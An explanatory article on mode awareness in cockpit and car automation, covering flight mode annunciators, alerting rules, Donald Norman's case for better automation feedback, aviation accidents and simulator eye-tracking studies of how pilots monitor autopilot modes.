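# Feedback That Keeps People Aware of an Automated System's Modes and Configuration, and Its Limits

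## What does it mean to know an automated system's mode?

Mode awareness is a person's knowledge of which mode an automated system is in, what the system does in that mode and what it will do next. It is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the evidence comes from airliners, whose pilots spend more of a flight managing computers than moving the controls. Losing track of a mode usually confuses a pilot only briefly, but it has occasionally contributed to a crash.

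Researchers, including the psychologist Donald Norman, have often proposed feedback as a remedy. If a system shows its settings through labels, lights, sounds or vibration, people don't have to remember them or work them out. But feedback is less effective when a system has more settings than a display can usefully convey. People also become less attentive over a long watch, and they stop responding to alarms when too many are needless.

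### Configuration, modes and supervision

The owner of a home thermostat chooses heating or cooling, sets a target temperature, perhaps enters a schedule, and decides whether a phone app may change any of this. These choices make up the thermostat's *configuration*, the full set of settings, modes, targets and permissions that determines how a system behaves at a given moment. Heating and cooling are *modes*, states in which the system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have a different effect in another mode. Raising the target temperature in heating mode starts the furnace, but in cooling mode the furnace stays off no matter how cold the room is. The owner is exercising *supervisory control*, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and intervening when needed, instead of operating it by hand.

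Pilots do the same kind of work with many more modes. An airliner's flight management system can follow a programmed route from takeoff through landing. Simpler versions are now used in single-engine training aircraft. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says this equipment puts the pilots of such aircraft in a "managerial role". It also warns that two otherwise identical aircraft can have autopilots with quite different functions.

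To manage a system, a person needs a *mental model* of it, an idea of how it works that they can use to predict what it will do. Mental models are often wrong. For example, many people believe that a higher target makes a simple on-off furnace heat the room faster. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) reported a comparable mistake by pilots. Some entered a new target, which would have told a human colleague what they wanted, and then waited for the aircraft to go there without activating a mode that would make it do so.

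### A mode error takes two parties

A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which the pilot enters the descent in a single window, and the autopilot's mode determines whether the number sets a vertical speed or an angle. Settings of 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same in the window, though they are hard to confuse when spoken aloud. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree path descends about 620 feet a minute, a quarter of the other rate.

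*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, classes mode errors as breakdowns of the human-machine system, rather than simply human error or machine failure, because they require both a person and a machine. The person loses track of the mode or confuses which action belongs to which mode, and the same action on the machine means different things at different times. This matters for the choice of remedy, because an investigator who concludes only that the pilot forgot has missed the machine's part in the error.

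*E190 airliner's high rate of descent highlights importance of monitoring autoflight system modes* (2024), from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, describes a descent toward Alice Springs, Australia, in August 2023. The pilot flying the Embraer 190 inadvertently switched from a mode called flight level change to one called flight path angle, according to FlightGlobal's account of the findings. The captain was looking outside for terrain and did not notice. The descent steepened even while the pilot flying was trying to select a higher altitude. The aircraft went below 1,800 feet above the ground, descending at more than 3,000 feet a minute, before the crew disconnected the autopilot and flew manually.

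### When the system changes mode by itself

Early research on mode error dealt mostly with word processors and similar devices, which responded only to user input and let users work at their own pace. Losing track of the mode could therefore cause harm only if the user then acted, so the resulting mistakes were errors of commission.

Sarter and Woods extended the idea to supervisory control, where that safety disappears. A cockpit system may change mode because the pilot has just pressed a button, because the aircraft has reached a target that somebody programmed an hour ago, or because the software is keeping the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. An *indirect mode change* is one that the system makes without a direct command from the supervisor at that moment. A thermostat makes one harmlessly when its schedule switches to the night setting. In an aircraft, the change may call for a response,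 and a pilot who does not know about it will not respond. This failure to intervene is an error of omission.

Two other features of these systems make omissions easier. An automated system can carry out a long sequence of tasks unaided, so a wrong setting may have no visible effect until much later. When two people share the controls, one can change the configuration without the other knowing.

The 1990 crash of an Indian A320 at Bangalore shows how obscure the trigger for a mode change can be. The aircraft entered a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the throttles go to idle, the autopilot holds the selected speed by pitching the nose, and altitude limits programmed earlier no longer apply. Sarter and Woods list three ways into that mode. A pilot could pull the altitude knob after choosing a lower altitude, or pull the speed knob while a mode called EXPEDITE was active. The third way, which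 contributed to the accident, was to choose a lower altitude while the autopilot was levelling off, within 200 feet of its target. On their reading, the pilot cannot have known that the aircraft was inside the 200 feet, so he had no reason to expect a mode change and may not have been watching for one. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

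An *automation surprise* is an event in which the system does something its supervisor did not expect. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported an average of about three surprises each per year, rarely with serious consequences. Automation-related incidents rose from 8.6% of filings to NASA's safety reporting system in 2015 to 11.2% in 2024, according to an analysis by the data firm AviatorDB that General Aviation News (2026) published. This is weak evidence about the rate per flight, since the share can rise simply because more aircraft carry the equipment, but it does make it hard to argue that pilots have outgrown the problem.

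### What, why and what next

Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, said that the most common questions pilots ask in highly automated cockpits are what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added another: how in the world did we get into that mode?

Knowing *what* an automated system is doing, *why*, and *what it will do next* requires different kinds of knowledge. A label can tell a pilot what the autopilot is doing only if the pilot knows what the label entails. In "vertical speed" mode, for instance, the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's pitch to hold the chosen rate of climb. If the aircraft has no automatic throttles and the engine cannot sustain that rate, the autopilot will keep raising the nose until the wing stalls. A pilot who can read the label but does not know this is only partly aware of the mode. To know why the autopilot is in a mode,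 the pilot usually has to use a mental model of the system to work out which rule or event caused it. What the autopilot will do next depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

Designers address part of this last question by distinguishing active from armed modes. An *active* (or engaged) mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an *armed* mode will take over when a certain condition is met. Suppose a pilot is using heading mode to fly toward a radio course and has armed navigation mode. When the aircraft reaches the course, navigation mode replaces heading mode with no further action by the pilot. Some modes also arm automatically. On many autopilots, the pilot cannot arm glideslope mode, which follows a radio beam down to the runway. It arms when the receiver picks up the beam.

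### Reading the flight mode annunciator

The *flight mode annunciator* is the strip of short text labels in a cockpit that names the active and armed modes of the autopilot and autothrottle. It commonly runs along the top of the pilot's main flight display. US rules for large aircraft (FAA, 2024) require an indication of the current mode, armed modes, transitions, and reversions (fallbacks to a more basic mode). The position of a selector switch does not meet this requirement, because the system can change mode by itself and the switch shows only what the pilot last selected, which may no longer be what the autopilot is doing.

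The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which gives guidance on meeting the rule, recommends that the labels show what the system is doing, what it will be doing, and its targets, such as a selected speed or altitude. That covers two of Wiener's questions but not why the system is doing what it does. Labels for active and armed modes should differ in colour and position. When an armed mode becomes active, its label should flash or be boxed briefly, for example for ten seconds.

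Manufacturers follow the pattern with some variations. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* specifies green for active modes and white for armed ones. When an armed mode becomes active automatically, its label moves to the active field and appears in inverse colours for ten seconds. FlyByWire's *Flight Mode Annunciator*, the documentation for a flight simulator, describes an Airbus-style strip with five columns, cyan for armed modes, and a white box that surrounds a new label for ten seconds.

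To see the strip in use, suppose a light aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and its pilot wants to climb to 7,000. The pilot sets the new altitude and a climb rate of 500 feet a minute, then presses the vertical speed button, which on most units also arms the altitude mode. The climb takes four minutes. The colours in this example follow Garmin's convention.

| Moment | Active, in green | Armed, in white | What the autopilot does |
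|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 5,000 feet | ALT | (blank) | Holds 5,000 feet |
| Climb begins | VS 500 FPM | ALT | Climbs at 500 feet a minute, ready to level off |
| Just below 7,000 feet | A capture label, on units that have one | (blank) | Lowers the nose to meet the new altitude |
| Level at 7,000 feet | ALT | (blank) | Holds 7,000 feet |

ALT means "will level off" in one place and colour and "is holding this altitude" in the other. According to the FAA handbook, the most common mistake in climbs and descents is failing to arm the altitude mode. If the pilot made that mistake in this example, the aircraft would climb through 7,000 feet, and the only warning on the strip during those four minutes would be a blank space where a white ALT should be.

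Altitude capture is brief but causes a disproportionate amount of trouble. If the pilot changes a setting during capture, many light-aircraft autopilots cancel it and keep climbing. At Bangalore, a new altitude entered during the equivalent phase put the aircraft into an idle-power descent. The FAA guidance singles out altitude capture as deserving its own label, because the pilot's actions may have different effects during it.

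The strip works only if someone reads it, so pilots learn to check it after every command to confirm that the mode they chose is armed or active, and to include it in their regular instrument scan. The ACT ARC, an advisory committee to the FAA on airline training, wanted pilots to show that they can "select, interpret, and anticipate" the modes. Anticipating is probably the hardest of these. In *Automation Surprises*, a magazine column for pilots, Trescott (2026) recommends always having the next two things in mind, down to the button presses, and cautions that presetting an altitude too early can itself cause a surprise.

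### Status displays and alerts

The flight mode annunciator is a *status display*. It stays on in both normal and abnormal operation, and pilots get its information by looking at it. An *alert* appears when the crew needs to be aware of something, and designers build it to interrupt. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) reserves alerts for conditions outside normal operation and requires that status messages not interfere with alerts.

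US rules grade alerts by urgency. The FAA (2022) says a warning calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution for immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory for awareness and perhaps a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, and an alert must stop when the condition that triggered it ends. An advisory typically uses one sense and appears where the crew will look from time to time, so it is rather like a status display.

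Mode changes don't fit this scheme well. Most are routine, and a chime for each would be a nuisance, so the FAA guidance on autopilots recommends sounds only for special cases. But it also notes from service experience that a busy crew may miss a changed label that is unclear or not noticeable enough. It therefore tells designers to add an alert where missing the change would be dangerous, such as when the autopilot loses the approach mode, which guides the aircraft toward the runway.

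People can also come to rely on an alert instead of looking for themselves. From the early 1970s, regulators required commercial jets to have altitude alerting systems, which typically chime as the aircraft nears or leaves its selected altitude. Altitude deviations fell, but reports showed that some pilots listened for the chime instead of watching the altimeter, so when they missed the chime, they had nothing else to alert them to the error. According to the FAA handbook, specialists call this primary-secondary task inversion, because the backup has become the main source of information.

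Mode changes still surprise crews. The ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025) describes an Embraer 190 with 49 passengers that was starting an instrument approach to Darwin, in northern Australia, on 12 February 2025 when its approach mode unexpectedly disarmed and the autopilot reverted to two basic modes. The investigators left open whether a synchronisation problem in the system or an inadvertent action by the pilot flying caused this. The pilot flying neither re-engaged the approach mode nor disconnected the autopilot, and the ATSB (2025) judged in its final report that this likely contributed to the aircraft straying sideways out of the approach path, below the minimum safe altitude and without reliable outside visual reference. The crew continued the approach and landed uneventfully.

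## Why was better feedback proposed as the remedy?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk work, Norman (1989) argued that automation caused trouble because it did its work without keeping anyone informed of how the work was going. By the late 1980s, other critics were blaming "overautomation", which is also a natural explanation when a crew misses a change like the one near Darwin. They held that automation takes people out of the control loop, erodes their skills and lowers their morale. Bainbridge (1983) had also warned that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Norman accepted these complaints but did not conclude that there was too much automation.

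The phrase "in the loop" comes from control theory. A controller compares a system's actual state with the desired state and acts to reduce the difference. The measurement of the actual state is called feedback. A pilot flying by hand is part of this loop and learns about the aircraft's state as a by-product of flying it. An autopilot gets feedback from its own sensors, so it can control the aircraft even if none of that feedback reaches the pilot.

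### Three cases from the cockpit

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, lost power in its outer right engine. In Norman's account, the loss was slow, the autopilot compensated until it could do no more, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled into a dive of 31,500 feet. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), however, the crew knew about the engine well before they lost control. The flight engineer had told the captain of the flameout and was trying to restart the engine, but the captain did not know how hard the autopilot was working to keep the wings level.

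That autopilot could move the ailerons and spoilers on the wings but not the rudder, which is the main control for countering a dead engine on one side. It therefore turned the control wheel further and further to the left, up to a limit of 22.9 degrees. The flight recorder preserved the sequence:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° left |
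| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Wings level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right |

For over a minute, the control wheel turned a long way but the bank angle barely changed, so the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, gave no sign of trouble. The NTSB found that, apart from the falling airspeed, only the wheel would have shown the captain that the situation was getting worse. The wheel was outside his regular instrument scan, and his hands were not on it. By the time he disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to get the nose down faster, the aircraft was already nearly on its side. He regained control at around 9,500 feet, and two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

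The investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", which is Norman's point. But the crew did have some feedback. Once the bank to the right began, the attitude indicator showed it for about fifty seconds, right next to the airspeed indicator that the captain was staring at. The first officer also told him that the aircraft was banking, though only around the time the autopilot came off. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days without an upset.

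The fuel leak turned out better. In a report to NASA's safety reporting system in February 1987, a captain described levelling off at 35,000 feet in a three-engine jet. The second officer, who managed the fuel, mentioned that he was feeding all three engines from tank 2, yet the gauge for tank 3 was dropping. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. With the autopilot off, the aircraft tended to roll. The second officer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing. By then the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for the difference all along.

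Norman's remaining case involved no automation. In June 1979, an Air New England commuter aircraft descended below its glide path in fog and crashed into woods near Hyannis, on Cape Cod. The captain died, and the first officer and six passengers were seriously injured. The first officer had made nearly all the required callouts, and the captain had answered none of them. This did not alarm the first officer, because the captain rarely answered. The captain was also the airline's president, had just hired the first officer, and often flew low. In Norman's account, the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead from a heart attack. According to the Aviation Safety Network, however, the NTSB could not determine conclusively why the crew failed to react. It believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired him, and it also faulted the crew's coordination.

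United Airlines had earlier found something similar in a simulator. When captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during an approach, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

The Hyannis crash shows that people can lose track of a flight without any automation, but it doesn't rule out automation as a cause on flights that use it.

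### An autopilot and a talkative first officer

To isolate what was missing, Norman proposed two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to the autopilot; in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, the two cases are much the same, since somebody or something else is flying. If an engine then loses power or fuel leaks from a wing, the autopilot corrects for it silently. Norman expects that the first officer would instead say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason.

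The captain's hands are off the controls in both versions. If the captain still stays informed in one of them, giving up manual control cannot by itself destroy awareness. This part of the argument is sound, and it means that an airline might keep its autopilots and still keep its pilots informed. The fuel leak also suggests that a remark can be useful without containing a diagnosis. The second officer did not understand his gauge reading, but he mentioned it, and the captain investigated.

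However, the thought experiment provides no observations, and it depends on a first officer good enough to notice his own growing effort and think it worth mentioning, and on a captain who listens. Norman had in mind an "experienced, socialized crew", and he drew on Edwin Hutchins's research on navigation teams, whose constant talk kept members informed and helped catch errors. Not every crew talks like this. At Hyannis, the captain was flying and, like an autopilot, said nothing to the first officer.

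The two cases being compared also differ in more than communication. A first officer flying the 747 by hand would have had rudder pedals and might have solved the problem without saying anything.

### Why designers leave it out

Norman partly blamed designers who are insensitive to what operators need, but he thought there was also a natural reason for leaving out feedback: "The automation itself doesn't need it!" Someone whose job is to build an autopilot that holds a heading has finished once it does, and showing the pilot how much effort this takes will not make it hold the heading any better.

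The need for feedback appears only when the equipment fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. Norman's answer to the designer is that the operator is there because such situations occur. If the equipment could cope with everything, nobody would have to supervise it or be kept informed. Until equipment can do that, he argued, designers should assume that errors and unexpected events will occur, even though they cannot know which ones.

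### What Norman conceded

Norman blames "inappropriate" feedback in his subtitle, a better word than "missing" because, as he admitted, the information was technically there in all three cases. An autopilot of that kind moves the same control wheel that the pilots use, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen that the wheel was off centre, but nothing drew attention to it.

While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a full-motion Boeing 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The second officer had read the report of the original incident, but normal cockpit activities drew his attention elsewhere and he failed to notice the position of the wheel. The group decided afterwards that the wheel was not a very salient clue. One informal run cannot show how often pilots would miss it, and Norman planned a careful replication and a formal test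 of the two thought experiments. But the officer missed a cue he had read about, which suggests that it is not enough to have the information in the cockpit, or even to tell pilots where to look.

An alarm can make a cue salient, but Norman considered the alarms of his day a good example of how not to inform people, since each instrument had its own fixed threshold and its own buzzer. He wanted feedback more like the talk of a good crew, continual but unobtrusive, and said that nobody yet knew how to build it. Existing attempts gave the operator either too little information or too many intrusive prompts. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) has since applied Bainbridge's term "irony", meaning a solution that makes its problem worse, to the remedies of human factors itself, including design.

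A monitor designed around one past accident is a narrow fix, because the next accident will probably involve a different system. Norman wrote that any competent computer scientist could program a monitor for excessive movement of the controls. On the China Airlines flight, a message at half the autopilot's limit would have appeared at least a minute and a half before the captain disconnected the autopilot. Catching the fuel leak would have required more general reasoning. Software would have had to detect that the valves were set to feed every engine from tank 2, infer that the level in tank 3 should therefore stay constant, and recognize that the falling gauge contradicted this. In 1989, artificial intelligence laboratories could do this sort of reasoning for particular cases but not in general, and they did not know how to deliver the result as a tactful colleague would.

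### Less intelligent, or more?

Norman argued that automation should become either less intelligent or more intelligent, because the intermediate level was the worst. The equipment of his day was at that level. It could take over the work but could not handle every abnormality or report sensibly on its own performance.

The China Airlines flight offers some support for both less automation and more. The NTSB thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand, and his training manual told him to trim the rudder and disengage the autopilot after an engine failure. But an autopilot that could use the rudder might have kept the wings level for much longer.

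"Intelligence" here covers both skill at controlling the aircraft and the ability to report on how that is going, and an autopilot can improve at one without improving at the other. An autopilot with more skill but no more to report will stay silent for longer, and it may leave the crew with a harder problem when it reaches its limit. Better reporting would help even if the skill stayed the same. So the middle level of intelligence seems dangerous mainly where an autopilot's skill exceeds its ability to report, and Norman's argument supports better reporting more strongly than it supports a move to either extreme.

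Norman acknowledged that accident rates had been falling as cockpit automation spread, and that people usually credited the automation, the same half-capable kind he was criticising. His criticism is consistent with this, because a system can make flying safer overall while making its rare failures harder to handle. But three hand-picked cases, one of them without automation, can't establish that a middle level of capability is the most dangerous overall. Establishing that would require comparing accident rates at several levels.

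### From cockpits to cars

Norman later applied the argument to cars, whose drivers have less training than pilots and far less time. In his 2006 lecture *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, he described a friend using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down to follow the car ahead. After a long time in slow traffic, the friend forgot the system was on. When he turned off at his exit, the lane ahead was empty, and the car accelerated to highway speed. Engineers who heard the story from Norman first blamed the driver for forgetting, then proposed that the navigation system should recognise exits. Norman complained that the dashboard did not show what the system was doing. He said that even with ordinary cruise control, the light may stay on after the driver has braked and the system has stopped holding the speed.

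He concluded that there should be only two levels of automation, full and none. His examples of full automation included anti-skid brakes and home thermostats, so he seems to have meant automation that does a job completely, however small the job.

As Norman described it, Honda's lane-keeping system broke this rule on purpose. It supplied only 80% of the steering force needed to return the car to its lane, so that the driver had to keep steering, and it beeped if the driver didn't. If the driver still did nothing, it switched itself off. Norman found this alarming, but the designers were trying to solve a real problem, because drivers would stop paying attention if the car always corrected itself.

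By 2014, Norman's own explanation had shifted toward complacency. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) recalled his 1989 paper as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it learn to be complacent. That paper had mainly blamed equipment that gave too little feedback. A better display may not cure complacency, and Norman's remedy expanded accordingly. He proposed that drivers keep making high-level decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car does the precise steering and braking. He also wanted the car to indicate when its automation is nearing its limits, perhaps by vibrating the wheel or seat, but without too many signals, which he thought worse than too few.

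Stanton, Young and Walker suggest in *The psychology of driving automation*, a published discussion with Norman, that automation is unlikely to leave drivers with spare attention, because the attention people have available depends on how much the task demands. If so, a driver with little to do may also have little attention for feedback.

Timing is also a harder constraint in a car. Norman (2016), in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, estimated that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening, during which a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 900 feet. The captain of the 747 had more than three minutes. Feedback that starts when a car's automation fails will often come too late, so the driver needs to have been following events already.

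Norman also had to correct the paper he was introducing, which he had written with Steve Casner and Edwin Hutchins. The three had written that an Airbus's automation fought its crew for control at a 1988 air show and flew the aircraft into trees. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown so low and slowly that the aircraft could not clear the trees. The three apologised and said that their conclusions did not depend on the example, which is fair. Still, as with China Airlines, the retelling supported the argument better than the investigators' account did.

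Norman (2015) did not want to wait for perfect automation before putting it on the road. In *Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers*, he wrote that he feared the rush toward full automation but feared the spread of distracting devices in cars even more. 33rd Square quoted him as concluding that imperfect automation was already preferable to "today's distracted and imperfect drivers".

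## Do trained supervisors notice and understand the modes they are shown?

The flight mode annunciator is designed to inform the crew, and pilots train to read it. It is therefore a fairer test of whether feedback keeps people aware of modes than the off-centre control wheel in Norman's cases, which was not designed for that purpose. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested this with airline pilots in simulators. The pilots looked at the annunciator less than would be expected from their training, often failed to notice when it was wrong, and did not always know what a correct label meant.

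### An aborted takeoff at 40 knots

In an experiment published in 1993, Sarter and Woods studied 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, while an instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control. The flight included situations that the researchers had found troublesome for pilots in earlier surveys and training observations, and the researchers asked questions during it.

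One question, asked just before takeoff, was how the pilot would abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. To take off in this aircraft, the pilot moves the thrust levers partway forward and presses a button. The autothrottle then enters a mode labeled N1, a measure of engine speed, and moves the levers to takeoff thrust. At 64 knots the label changes to THR HOLD. The autothrottle then stops moving the levers, and the pilot can move them to any position.

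Below 64 knots, however, the autothrottle still adjusts thrust toward its target. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots, thrust falls below the target, and the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again while the pilot is trying to stop. To prevent this, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Their procedure was "Throttles back, reversers, and manual brakes". When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised that they had forgotten this step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting was standard procedure but did not know what would happen otherwise.

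The pilots described the abort aloud rather than flying it. In a real abort, the pilot's hand would be on the levers and might feel them move. Sarter and Woods doubted that feeling this would be enough, because a pilot who does not know how the autothrottle works has no reason to expect the levers to move. By their count, 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand what the autothrottle does during takeoff. Three more knew this but did not apply it to the question, which psychologists call *inert knowledge*.

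### Labels that pilots could not predict

Pilots can use the annunciator to catch a fault only if they know what it should show. Five of the 20 pilots expected to see both N1 and THR HOLD during takeoff, twelve named only one, and three named neither. Only one pilot could predict the whole sequence of takeoff labels, although most of the group flew the aircraft professionally.

The pilots had similar trouble getting out of a mode. Suppose an aircraft is following the radio beams down to the runway in approach mode, and a controller tells the crew to turn at once to avoid another aircraft. Three methods would disengage the mode. Three pilots knew all of them, seven knew none, and six thought that pressing the approach button a second time would work.

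Later in the flight, at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal. When this happens, the glideslope indicator and steering bars disappear from the display, and the aircraft keeps descending at its current rate. A warning flag appears only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking straight at the display. Nobody timed them, so this is an observer's impression, but an aircraft at 3,000 feet on a normal approach is only about four minutes from landing. Sarter and Woods concluded that the absence of something may be a poor way to indicate a fault. A pilot who forgets to arm the altitude mode gets the same kind of cue.

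Experience helped with some things. Five of the six pilots in training entered a new target at least once without engaging a mode to pursue it, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route. On most of the harder questions, though, the experienced pilots did not do much better than the trainees. Sarter and Woods suggested that poor feedback might be a reason. The revealing situations are rare, and when one occurs, a pilot who can't see what the automation did has little chance to learn from it.

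### What pilots look at

In the 1993 experiment, an observer had to infer what the pilots had seen. Sarter then worked with Randall Mumaw, a human factors specialist at Boeing, and the psychologist Christopher Wickens on a study that also recorded eye movements. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and then took a test of their mental models (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*).

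In the results, published in 2007, the pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the main flight display but only 2.5% looking at the annunciator within it, according to a review for the FAA, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024). An average glance at the annunciator lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on that display. If those averages held for the whole hour, each pilot looked at the annunciator for about 90 seconds in total, glancing at it once every 16 seconds.

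Three times during the flight, the researchers replaced a label with one that made no sense at that point. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the annunciator, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, on one of the three occasions.

This test was harsh in one respect, because the researchers changed the label but not the aircraft's behaviour, so a pilot who checked the altitude and speed would have found them normal. This objection doesn't apply to another part of the flight, where the label was correct and ignoring it had consequences.

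In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe 20 pilots who had to enter a new cruising altitude after air traffic control changed it. Entering it put the autopilot into a mode called VNAV ALT, which keeps the aircraft level when it reaches the point where its programmed descent should begin. To descend on schedule, the pilot had to get the autopilot back into VNAV PTH. Four pilots did so in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had stayed level.

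### Keeping track without the annunciator

A pilot who rarely reads the annunciator may still know roughly what the autopilot is doing. In a 2006 study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker, 12 professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737 simulator. Sarter reports that the flights produced 418 mode changes, 247 commanded by the pilots and 171 made by the automation. The pilots looked at the annunciator within ten seconds of 47% of the changes and between ten and twenty seconds after another 13%. They never checked the remaining 40%. If a new label stayed boxed for ten seconds, as the FAA guidance suggests, the pilots would have missed the box for more than half of the changes.

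Björklund and his colleagues found no significant difference between how often pilots checked mode changes the automation made on its own and how often they checked changes they had just commanded, although it would make sense to check the automation's own changes more often. They concluded that crews kept track of the autopilot in a variety of ways and relied little on the annunciator.

One of those ways is to watch the aircraft. In a 1999 experiment by Huettig and colleagues in an Airbus A340 simulator, the pilots flying spent 4.7% of their time looking at the annunciator and far more looking at the altimeter, airspeed and artificial horizon. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked them what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, speed and position well, but they often knew that some mode was engaged without being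 able to name it.

This habit is reasonable up to a point. If the aircraft is climbing at the right speed toward the right altitude, the pilot has good evidence that the mode is suitable for now. But the instruments show little about what will happen next. Until the descent is due, only the mode label distinguishes an aircraft cruising in VNAV ALT from one cruising in VNAV PTH.

Pilots still have this difficulty in newer cockpits. Dill and Young, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, analysed more than 230 approaches that ten airline crews flew in 2013 in a NASA simulator resembling a Boeing 787. At least one of the two pilots was looking at the annunciator for about 12% of the flight. That is much more than 2.5%, but it combines both pilots, and the aircraft and flights were different. The pilot monitoring, who watches while the other flies, looked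 at it every 4.1 seconds on average, and the pilot flying every 9.5 seconds.

Yet the pilots looked slightly less often than usual in the five seconds before and after a mode change. A pilot commanding a change may have been looking at the button. Dill and Young saw no significant effect on safety, but pointed out that a pilot who misses the change must remember the old label to recognise that the current one is new.

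### Two pilots looking at the same things

Airliners have two pilots, so one can catch what the other misses. In the Amsterdam–London study, the pilot flying checked 56% of mode changes and the other pilot checked 65%, so the 40% that went unchecked seems to be a rate for individual pilots, not crews. Both pilots would miss about 15% of changes if their lapses were unrelated, and up to 35% if they tended to miss the same ones.

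Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, studied 17 Boeing 737 crews on simulated arrivals at London Heathrow. The pilots swapped roles and flew with and without the autopilot. Jarvis recorded how long each pilot looked at the attitude indicator and the navigation display during a 375-second stretch, and had usable data from 32 of the 34 pilots.

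| Role | Autopilot | Attitude indicator | Navigation display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying | Off | 213 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Pilot flying | On | 48 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Pilot monitoring | Off | 58 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Pilot monitoring | On | 40 seconds | 50 seconds |

With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude indicator and more at the navigation display. The pilot monitoring shifted in the same direction instead of compensating. The crew's combined time looking at the attitude indicator fell from 271 seconds to 88.

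Jarvis explained the shift with a model in which four factors determine where people look: the salience of a display, the effort of turning to it, the expectation of finding something new there, and the value of that information. In simplified form, with a weight on each term:

attention = salience − effort + (expectancy × value)

Because the model multiplies expectancy by value, a display that rarely shows anything unexpected will attract little attention, even if the rare surprise would be important. Jarvis applied this to the attitude indicator, which seldom shows anything unexpected while the autopilot is working. He considered it unrealistic for regulators to ask pilots to monitor their instruments as though they were flying by hand, because pilots would have to act against what experience has taught them. The same reasoning plausibly applies to mode labels, which are small and usually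 show what the pilot expects.

Jarvis did not measure attention to the annunciator, and Dill and Young found that pilots monitoring looked at it more than twice as often as pilots flying, so the two pilots' attention does not overlap completely. But Jarvis's results cast doubt on the phrase "inadequate monitoring" in accident reports. Investigators normally infer inadequate monitoring when a crew misses something, although both pilots may have been actively monitoring the same place.

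### Not looking, not seeing and not understanding

The VNAV ALT episode shows why it is useful to distinguish the ways feedback can fail. Four pilots dealt with the mode, and seven others apparently never looked at the label. The remaining nine looked at it but did nothing. They may have failed to take it in, or they may have read it correctly without knowing that the aircraft would not descend. Mumaw and Billman accept both explanations, and eye movements do not show which is correct.

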